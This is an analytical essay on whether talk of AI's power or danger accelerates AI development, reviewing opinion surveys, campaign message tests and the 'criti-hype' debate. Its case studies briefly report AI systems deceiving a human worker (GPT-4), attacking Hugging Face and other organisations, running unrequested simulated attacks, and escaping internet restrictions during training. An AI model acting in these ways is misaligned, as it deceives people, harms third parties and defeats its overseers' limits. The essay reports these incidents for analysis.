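Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, made an early attempt. They surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, with money from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and from Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, in which America and China were investing billions in surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. One group read nothing more. Each of the other groups also read a short news article:

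- *Stay ahead.* America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- *Risk of war.* The race could make a catastrophic war more likely, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- *Common humanity.* The race could make a catastrophic war more likely, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

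Respondents then said whether America should invest more in military AI even if that made the arms race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. Only the article quoting Musk changed their answers, lowering support for military investment. The online version of this part of the study, the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, gives the fall as 27%, while Zhang and Dafoe's summary calls it slight. These descriptions would be more consistent if the figure meant 0.27 points on the answer scale.

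The article about staying ahead had no detectable effect, but the comparison group had also just read about a race with China. The experiment therefore shows only that saying more about the race made no difference, which is weaker evidence than it seems against the fear that talk of rivals makes people want to race. The Musk result is also weak evidence. Hawking's article included the same claim about war and had no effect, and testing three articles on two questions gave six chances for an effect to appear by luck.

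Many respondents saw no conflict between the two policies. People's answers to one question barely predicted their answers to the other (the correlation was −0.05).

Even in 2026, it is hard to find a direct follow-up that randomly assigns people to read about AI's power, extinction or China and then measures whether they want a pause. Later experiments each cover part of the question.

### When AI sounds more powerful

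Zhang and Dafoe's survey also includes a rough test of the importance message. Respondents gave their views on developing AI, which the survey illustrated with uses like translation and diagnosing disease, and on developing "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, while 31% supported developing high-level machine intelligence and 27% opposed it. Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports an average difference of 0.24 of a point on a five-point scale.

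The survey defined the powerful machines by what they could do, not by any danger they posed. Even so, 34% of respondents expected them to be bad for humanity, including 12% who expected something extremely bad, possibly extinction. Only 26% expected them to be good. Unlike Karnofsky's friend, many respondents seem to have found the idea of such powerful AI slightly off-putting.

The people most able to build or fund AI were more likely to support developing the powerful machines. Support was 47% among those with household incomes above $100,000, compared with 24% among those with incomes below $30,000. It was 45% among people with programming or computer science experience, compared with 23% among everyone else. Even the two more supportive groups favored ordinary AI more, at close to 60%. On average, then, they did not become more enthusiastic when the machines were more powerful, though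 a few people in them may have.

All the respondents considered both kinds of AI, so the survey did not compare randomly chosen groups. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu varied the description at random in a pilot with 199 Americans. They described a technology, such as an AI system, either as among the most advanced, with great economic potential, or as average, with limited potential. They asked whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. The more impressive description raised the average answer by 0.02 on a scale where the average was about 3. With so few people, the true effect could be anywhere from about -0.3 to +0.3.

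The technology's country of origin mattered more. Respondents rated an advanced technology 3.5 on average if it was American and 2.6 if it came from a competitor. This suggests that people wanted to keep a rival's technology out, but Zhang and Zu asked only about using the technology, so the result doesn't show whether respondents also wanted America to build something better.

### Warnings of extinction

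Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran much larger experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A fourth group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that writing style would not differ between the groups.

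The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which respondents still thought were more likely than a catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi studied whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms like deepfakes and lost jobs, which is a different question from whether it speeds up AI development. An investor could worry about both extinction and deepfakes and still fund an AI lab, while a voter could forget about deepfakes because she was busy campaigning to ban superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) treats the two questions separately, first considering whether talk of extinction increases investment and then whether more investment would distract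 anyone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't show how such talk affects funding or regulators' attention.

We could have learned more about speed from Hoes and Gilardi's second study, which also asked how powerful people thought AI was and whether they supported policies to govern it. If the extinction headlines made AI seem more powerful without making people want more regulation, advocates would have reason to worry. The article's main text doesn't give these results, but Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so another researcher may be able to work them out.

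Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot study in which 100 people each read one of four texts about catastrophic risk, which took about three minutes. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson took this as confirmation that short texts can easily change people's views.

Wilson's design can't support that conclusion, because he had no comparison group and asked people how the text had changed their minds instead of measuring their views before and after. Someone who has just read a warning can usually guess which answer the researcher wants, and 20 of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and family. The statistic he cites as a moderate effect on concern measures how much the four texts differed from one another, not how much reading any of them changed people.

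AI experts are closer to the people in Karnofsky's argument. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), short readings about risk did not significantly change experts' beliefs. Many of these experts had little previous exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, so familiarity with the arguments probably doesn't fully explain the result. If short readings do so little to change experts' beliefs, a short warning to them may do little good or harm.

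### Message tests by campaigners and interest groups

Groups that want to mobilise people have run their own tests. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. The researchers work for the campaign agency Blue State, a think tank called the Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, where marketing veterans now promote AI safety. They found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. This fits Seismic's earlier polling in 2025, in which existential risk ranked last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group, according to Transformer.

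Campaigners use such findings to choose their opening lines. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, for example, cites Hoes and Gilardi to support starting with the worries people already have. But a message that fails to mobilise people doesn't necessarily speed up AI development and may have no effect on it.

In August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that in the first round people supported six policies on AI whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The script told them to worry because Musk, Altman and Amodei had issued warnings, an argument that liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Engagious rewrote the script for the second round, after the full extent of the attack on Hugging Face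 by OpenAI's agents became known.

If the first result holds more widely, advocates could win support for rules without first persuading people that AI will be immensely powerful. That would make it easier to talk about AI's risks without also stressing its importance, at least when the audience is voters. But the rules voters support may not slow AI down.

Supporters of data centres also test messages, and their results are useful because they measure willingness to build. *Jobs Wins the Argument*, by the Rainey Center, a policy group, compared nine arguments for data centres in pairs. The argument about blue-collar jobs won 65% of its pairings, while the AI arms race won 40% and an argument about Chinese data storage won 39%. In another test, the Rainey Center found that taxes, jobs and fighting inflation all persuaded voters better than competition with China, although it thought the China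 argument still had some influence. Warnings about rivals may therefore make some voters want more data centres, but promises of local jobs are more persuasive.

### Leading the world or having stricter rules

Most Americans say they want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 people that spring, in which 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% rated it 10. Their concern about China becoming the leader was almost identical. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important for America to be the leader. The two surveys used different questions, so the lower percentages in 2026 don't show that enthusiasm had fallen.

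People answer differently when leadership has a price:

- Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. A survey of 2,299 voters in March 2025 had a similar result.
- In a June 2026 poll that Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026) describes, 54% said new data centres were not worth the strain on local electricity, water and infrastructure, while 29% said they were important for national security and competing with China.
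- Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a poll in which rules for AI were more popular than leading China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members' work is threatened by AI, commissioned the poll.

The preference for caution also appears outside the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey in seven countries that asked people to choose between packages of AI rules whose features varied at random. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation. The result in China leaned the same way but was too uncertain to establish a preference.

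In the same survey, people who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, and so did people who knew more about AI. This is some evidence that fear of AI and a wish to restrain it go together, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. Less reassuringly for advocates, RAND found that Americans who were more familiar with AI thought American leadership in it was more important, even after adjusting for sex, age and education. They were no more worried than others about China leading, so RAND suggests that they were mostly thinking about AI's opportunities.

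RAND's finding is the best polling evidence for Karnofsky's fear, because it is consistent with people becoming keener to win as they learn what AI can do. But it could also arise because people who already like technology use more of it, and someone can know ChatGPT well without believing in superintelligence. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because the same person may want American companies to be the best in the world and to obey strict rules.

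Few people seem to care intensely about either AI's importance or its risk. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), produced with the climate coalition America Is All In, ranked AI 30th of 40 issues by importance to Americans, though it was rising faster than any other issue. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 78% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI and that their outlook for its next ten years was negative. It also found that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little. A politician who ignored those majorities in early 2026 might not have lost many votes, but that was changing.

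### Whether power is easier to grasp than danger

Karnofsky's story depends on people finding AI's power easier to understand than its danger. Researchers could test this directly by explaining both to people new to the subject and later asking what they understood and remembered. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, but none tested comprehension or memory, and Wilson asked only about concern and support for regulation. The indirect evidence is mixed.

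Wilson cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 67% of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, but 72% worried about AI's risks only a little or not at all. This could be because AI's power is easier to grasp than its danger, or because people understand the danger but think it unlikely or far away. He also cites a YouGov poll in which 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause human extinction, so that idea can't be very hard to grasp.

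Karnofsky thinks it is hard to explain specifically how AI could escape the control of the people who built it. Wilson's friends often objected that AI is just a machine without desires. Of his four texts, the one about how AI might pursue harmful goals raised concern the least, with an average score of 1.24. A story about people gradually losing control raised it the most, with 1.88. This is weak evidence that misalignment is hard to explain and that a story helps, because the differences between the texts were small enough to be due to chance.

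Akshyae Singh, who co-founded the Frame Fellowship for video creators, disagrees that the danger is hard to explain. He told Transformer that he can explain it to his parents and many other people, and that specialists make it confusing by treating such conversations as an inconvenience. Many of the AI experts surveyed knew a great deal about making AI powerful but little about the arguments for danger. This may be because nobody had explained those arguments to them, not because they found them difficult.

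### From the public to the people who decide

Surveys record what people say, usually within minutes of reading something, while Karnofsky's argument is about what founders, investors and officials do over years. These studies are useful for predicting whether voters will accept restrictions, but much less so for predicting who will start a company.

Voters in these polls mostly chose stricter rules when they had to choose between those and winning the AI race, but officials in Washington have favored winning. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that after ChatGPT came out, three ideas became popular in American policy circles: that AGI would come soon, that it would come suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Officials concluded that America had to do everything it could to stop China from getting there first, and they used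 these three claims about AI's importance to argue for winning.

Officials in Washington already wanted to beat China, so this contrast doesn't show that the ideas changed their minds. Researchers have also studied officials much less than the public. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 and note that few studies cover political elites. But local policymakers don't decide whether the country should race to build superintelligence.

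A better study would recruit people nearer to these decisions, such as machine-learning engineers who are about to change jobs, investors in start-ups and legislators' staff. Researchers would give each person one of five briefings at random, all accurate and equally long:

| Briefing | AI's power | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| A | Not mentioned (an unrelated technology) | None |
| B | Explained | None |
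| C | Explained | To the builder |
| D | Explained | From rivals |
| E | Mentioned as little as possible | To the builder |

If people who got briefing B became more eager to build AI than those who got A, messages about AI's importance would look harmful. Comparing C with A would show whether a full warning has the same effect, and comparing E with C would show whether leaving out most of the talk about power helps.

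A week later, the researchers would test what people remembered about AI's power and danger. They would also ask how valuable the prize seems, how bad a disaster would be, how likely it is and whether a rival will go ahead anyway. They could borrow questions about speed from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which asked Americans about campaigns to slow AI down and about banning data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. They would also need to know who was new to the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), about an event at Harvard University, asked participants how much they had heard before that day.

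Survey answers don't commit participants to anything, so each participant would also get some real money to divide between an AI investment fund, a safety charity and something unrelated to AI. Two years later, the researchers would check who had joined or founded an AI company, who had invested in one and which bills the legislators had sponsored.

Even this study would probably fail to detect an effect on the rare founders who matter most. Suppose 1% of engineers would join or start a leading AI company within two years without a briefing, and a briefing raises this to 2%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the briefing instead raised the share from 0.1% to 0.2%, they would need more than 23,000 in each group, and there may not be enough suitable engineers willing to take part.

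Regular polling could measure some effects that an experiment can't, such as the effect of a warning that dominates the news for a week. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a daily survey of how much Americans support developing AI, which lets researchers compare opinion before and after an event. A similar survey of investors and engineers would be more useful here, though it couldn't separate the effect of a warning from the effect of whatever prompted it.

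The experiment also has an ethical problem, because giving thousands of engineers briefing B would speed up AI development if importance messages do have that effect.

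## Whether warnings of danger also promote AI products

When AI companies announce a model, they tell investors, engineers and officials that it is powerful and, increasingly, that it is dangerous. Some critics think the warning promotes the product as effectively as the claim of power does because, as Karnofsky noted, calling something dangerous usually implies that it is powerful. If the critics are right, warnings about risk can speed up AI development even when they don't mention any benefits.

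### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* in 2021 for criticism that relies on the hype it claims to oppose. Such critics accept the seller's account of what a technology can do but predict harms instead of benefits. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* cites an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling to investors. Doctorow is referring to the overblown claim that Meta is extraordinarily good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta controls our minds has accepted the same claim that attracts investors.

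Vinsel's complaint applies to people who have nothing to sell. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from the National Education Policy Center, recounts that in 2024 he criticised academics who condemn the harms of technology but study the latest hyped inventions, which are not yet used widely enough to do much harm.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. The letter had cited OpenAI's own paper on GPT-4 as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor thought GPT-4's scores on human exams showed little about its usefulness. They objected that people who wanted to restrain OpenAI had repeated its claims and had helped companies by "portraying them as creators of otherworldly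 tools".

They also thought fear gave companies an excuse for secrecy, since OpenAI had cited the danger of propaganda as a reason for revealing very little about GPT-4. Secrecy may be good for OpenAI, but it can keep rivals from copying a model, so it isn't clear that secrecy speeds up AI development overall.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further. In *The AI Con*, they call "AI" a marketing term and p(doom) "a ruse" that fills people with awe at the technology and distracts them from the harm it does now. Their examples of that harm include Detroit police arresting innocent people because of faulty face recognition. In their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they accuse corporate labs of using pseudoscientific reports to misdirect regulators towards imaginary dangers. They treat campaigners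 much the same way. A 2026 episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, is about a panel on AI's existential threat that Senator Bernie Sanders held with Max Tegmark.

These critics disagree about how much AI can do. Bender and Hanna think that language models have no understanding and cannot reason, and that warnings about their power are therefore false advertising. Bender called companies' 2026 warnings about the dangers of their models a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor accept that criminals could misuse AI. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they write that AI might give attackers an advantage over schools, hospitals and power grids, and they want governments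 to strengthen the defences of these targets rather than restrict what companies can release. Vinsel's definition doesn't depend on how powerful the technology is, though the word "hype" suggests that critics have exaggerated.

Other versions of the objection are about regulation. The law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark that "Doomsaying is great marketing". He also expected an effort to prevent extinction to consist of vague white papers and workshops, which would cost far less than dealing with lost jobs or pollution. Kayser-Bril (2026) thinks AI companies fend off regulation by flooding the debate with possible future dangers. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares them with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research.

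Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against the distraction argument, at least for ordinary readers, but their published results don't show whether headlines about extinction made AI look like a better investment.

### Honest warnings can still advertise

The objection that warnings of danger also promote AI products applies equally to sincere warnings, though people often state it as an accusation of lying. If a frightened engineer tells an investor that a model can break into banks, the investor learns the same thing about the model as he would from a salesman, and he will probably trust the engineer more.

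Bender and Hanna acknowledge that sellers sometimes "seem to believe their own marketing". Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy* says people who promote a technology are indifferent to truth rather than dishonest, and reports that many investors urge founders to paint the most ambitious picture they can. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling" and says the companies choose to issue them. He wants them to explain what their products are good for, justify the costs and promise not to cause a catastrophe. His *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* blames the "eccentric way" a small group of companies pursues AI, a description that fits true believers better than cynics.

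A company that really is worried has no easy way to show it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that almost anything a company says about AI's future sounds suspicious. If a company says future models could be vastly more powerful, people ask why it is racing to build them.

Only the effect of the warning matters for the speed of AI, but the motive is a useful clue to the effect, because companies know their customers. If they warn in order to sell, they presumably expect warnings to sell. The two views of their motives lead to different predictions:

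| What to look at | If companies warn mainly to sell | If companies warn mainly because they are worried |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers they mention | Those that make the product look impressive | Those that make it look defective too |
| What they give up | Little | Sales, time or control |
| Publicity | As much as possible | They hold back even when nobody is watching |
| Independent tests | The claims shrink | The claims hold up |
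| Laws that would bind them | They oppose them | They support at least some |

Some common observations are consistent with a company's warnings being either sincere or meant to promote its products. A frightening announcement attracts press coverage whatever the reason for making it, and a company can be worried and still grow.

Warnings about misuse advertise AI to buyers more directly than warnings about misalignment do. A bank might pay a great deal for a model that finds security flaws, because it wants to find its own flaws before a thief does, but it wouldn't knowingly pay for a model that ignores its instructions. An investor, however, might still be impressed by a model clever enough to escape.

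### GPT-2 and the GPT-4 story

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI said it would not release the full version because people might use it to deceive or abuse others. It published a small version, then released larger ones in stages. Many headlines called the model too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of making its work hard to check.

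The misuse OpenAI feared from GPT-2 didn't occur on any obvious scale. Two graduate students built their own version in the summer of 2019, and OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In hindsight the warning was exaggerated, but that doesn't make it insincere, since OpenAI also described the staged release as an experiment in responsible publication.

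OpenAI lost almost no sales by being cautious with GPT-2, because it had no commercial product until 2020. It gained a lot of attention, and Microsoft invested in July 2019. But Microsoft also wanted OpenAI to run its models on Microsoft's cloud, and investors could see that GPT-2 wrote better than earlier models. The GPT-2 case therefore fits the advertising view quite well but does little to rule out the other view.

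The story of how GPT-4 tricked a human is a clearer case of exaggeration. Testers found that the model could get an online worker to solve a puzzle meant to block bots by pretending to have poor eyesight. OpenAI told the story in GPT-4's system card, a document that companies voluntarily publish about a model's training and failures. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), the card left out the prompts and human interventions that made the episode possible. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has since repeated the story to large audiences. Leaving out the human help made GPT-4 seem more dangerous and more capable, which is what the advertising view predicts.

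### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a better test, because by then the company had a large business to lose. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, through Project Glasswing. The organisations were to find and fix flaws in important software before similar models became common. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz", but thought the caution was warranted this time.

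Much of the evidence for the danger came from people outside Anthropic. Anthropic said Mythos had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Willison found a recent fix to code about that old. Maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had noticed that AI-generated bug reports had recently gone from mostly worthless to often very good. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* cites an evaluation in which Britain's AI Security Institute confirmed that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks.

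Anthropic's most dramatic comparison came from its own test of how often its models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Its previous model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times. Experts agreed that Mythos's abilities mattered, but some doubted the most alarming claims, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools, which anyone can download, have been better than people at finding some kinds of flaws for years. They still call Glasswing important, though insufficient on its own.

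The warning was therefore largely true, unlike the one about GPT-2. This counts against Bender's claim that such warnings are unsubstantiated, but not against the broader objection that they serve as advertising, because a true claim about a product's power can sell it even better than a false one.

It's harder to say what the restriction cost Anthropic. The company gave up sales to everyone outside the programme and offered $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. But credits cost a company less than their face value, and these work as free samples for some of the richest customers in the world. The newsletter *AI #162*, which discussed a draft of Anthropic's announcement, noted that the high cost of running Mythos might have been interfering with its release. If so, Anthropic gave up less than it seemed to. However, it could have offered Mythos to the public at a high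 price, and it did not.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* offers a different reading, in which Anthropic was following its founders' plan for a safety-focused lab to discover dangerous abilities first and help others prepare. That motive is sincere, but acting on it requires Anthropic to remain a leading lab, which speeds up AI development.

Anthropic also lost some control when the Trump administration began to dictate who could use the newest models. That loss is unlikely to have been part of a marketing plan, though Anthropic may not have foreseen it.

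### GPT-6 Astra and its shelved successor

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under its own rules, and the highest rating is "Critical". In August 2026, according to Reuters, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it called Astra its first Critical model. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers and claimed that the model led the field in cybersecurity and other subjects. The Critical rating and the sales claim describe nearly the same ability, and a customer could read either as praise.

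Some of OpenAI's other decisions made Astra less useful to buyers. OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the version it sold refuses advanced hacking requests. Later tests also showed that the danger was real and that part of it was a defect, which would not help sell the model. According to The Next Web, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an early version of Astra with its safeguards off carried out simulated attacks nobody had asked for in 29.2% of test runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model.

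OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as advertising. The company planned to release the model to the public in October but shelved it because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within the limits people had set for it. The public learned this from The Wall Street Journal on 28 September. A company that wanted to use fear to promote its product would more likely have held an event. The decision also came at a bad time for OpenAI, since Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier and led at least one widely used ranking of models.

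But OpenAI could have made this decision to avoid lawsuits, without fearing a catastrophe. A model that exceeds its instructions could delete a customer's files or attack someone's computers, and the customer would sue. An ordinary software company would delay a product for the same reason.

### The training pauses

The pauses of 2026 are also hard to interpret, because they followed incidents that would have embarrassed any company. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. After an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access in September, OpenAI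 announced a broader pause covering its most capable models.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In August it said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These disclosures gave customers a reason to worry, and officials were already paying attention. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating the industry. Such worry and scrutiny do harm AI companies, but the harm comes mostly from the incidents rather than the warnings. Axios reported that the commission began its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so silence would not have prevented it.

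The pauses may have been damage control as much as worry or advertising. They delayed training, which postpones future products, but existing products stayed on sale, and OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September after the August pause.

Anthropic's decision to hold back a chatbot in 2022 is a better example of restraint without publicity. The company didn't campaign publicly about the delay at the time, and it gave up the chance to release the product that started the AI boom.

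### Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised to match it, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

Altman and Musk had little to lose by agreeing in principle, because if every company slows down together, none loses customers to the others and the leaders stay ahead. Admitting outside evaluators is a more convincing sign of worry because a company has to do it alone, and the evaluators might find something embarrassing. But Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. Earlier in the year it had also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and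 said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

The essay also contains a message about AI's importance. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". Five days later, Anthropic announced that Claude led about a quarter of the work on the company's next models. Readers could reasonably conclude from the essay both that people might lose control of this process, which would worry some of them, and that the company's product is about to improve much faster, which would interest investors.

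Some people in the industry evidently think the warnings are bad for business. In August, Amodei responded to the claim that he and other AI leaders had turned the public against AI by talking about its risks (reprinted in Willison, 2026). He blamed decades-old distrust of companies and governments. Some of his critics wanted Anthropic to run a cheerful marketing campaign. He thought it would fail because most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. If warnings were plainly good advertising, those critics would have had no reason to ask for a different message.

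### Warners with nothing to sell

Many people who warn about AI earn nothing from its sale, and some have lost money by speaking. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about risk (Fortune, 2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares vested, and warned that AI could kill everyone. The more than 1,100 employees who signed the July letter still had jobs and probably shares, so their motives are more mixed.

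*AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous*, a LessWrong essay, notes that the worry is older than the companies and argues that they would spend little on safety if the danger were only a marketing theme. The spending argument is weaker than it looks, because safety research also makes products more reliable. The researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that the idea that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", according to openparliament.ca. He thought chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but that they were mostly desperate for someone to defuse the race. Altman's private email to Musk in 2015 supports Krueger's view, since Altman had no customers to impress.

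These replies answer Bender and Hanna's charge that the danger is an industry ruse, but not Vinsel's argument. Hinton's resignation made his warning more credible, and a credible warning about AI's power may promote the industry more effectively than an advertisement. He told The New York Times that he had thought general AI was decades away and no longer did, which an investor could treat as a reason to invest while ignoring the rest of the interview.

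Companies' dealings with lawmakers support different explanations of their warnings. OpenAI lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law in 2023 and opposed the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. This makes it less likely that OpenAI warned of danger to get strict rules that would keep out smaller rivals. But it fits Calo's and Kayser-Bril's suspicion that companies prefer talking about distant dangers to obeying rules now. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. A company would want that if it was sincerely worried, or if it hoped one mild federal law would replace many stricter state laws.

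### Whether the money followed

AI companies grew very quickly in the year of their loudest warnings. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was earning at a rate of more than $65 billion a year. At the end of September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's rate at nearly $70 billion. Another outlet had reported about $40 billion six weeks earlier, and the jump is large enough to doubt. On 29 September, a day after the news about GPT-6.1, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

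At most, these figures show that the warnings and pauses had not ruined the companies. They don't show that the warnings brought in the money, because the products were also getting much better. Astra set records in mathematics and reasoning in the same month that OpenAI labelled it Critical, so customers who wanted a better model for programming or mathematics had a reason to buy it even without the warnings.

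The timing also counts against giving Mythos much credit for Anthropic's growth. Amodei said the company's revenue and usage grew in the first quarter of 2026 at a pace that would multiply them by 80 in a year, which means they roughly tripled in three months. That quarter ended a week before Anthropic announced Mythos. The company's earlier warnings might have helped, but it had been giving those for years while it was much smaller.

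A company could test directly whether warnings help sell its products by showing potential customers two accurate announcements of the same model, only one of which mentions the danger, and recording who buys. Some companies may already have done this, since they test most of their marketing, but they would have little reason to publish the result. Courts could also order companies to release internal emails about how to word a warning, just as emails released in Musk v. Altman showed what OpenAI's founders were thinking.

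A warning can win customers without speeding up AI development as a whole. If a bank chooses Anthropic over OpenAI because Mythos sounds formidable, Anthropic gains business that OpenAI loses. The warning speeds up development when it persuades the bank to buy AI it would not otherwise have bought, an investor to move money into AI from something else, or a rival to work faster so that it can announce a similarly formidable model.
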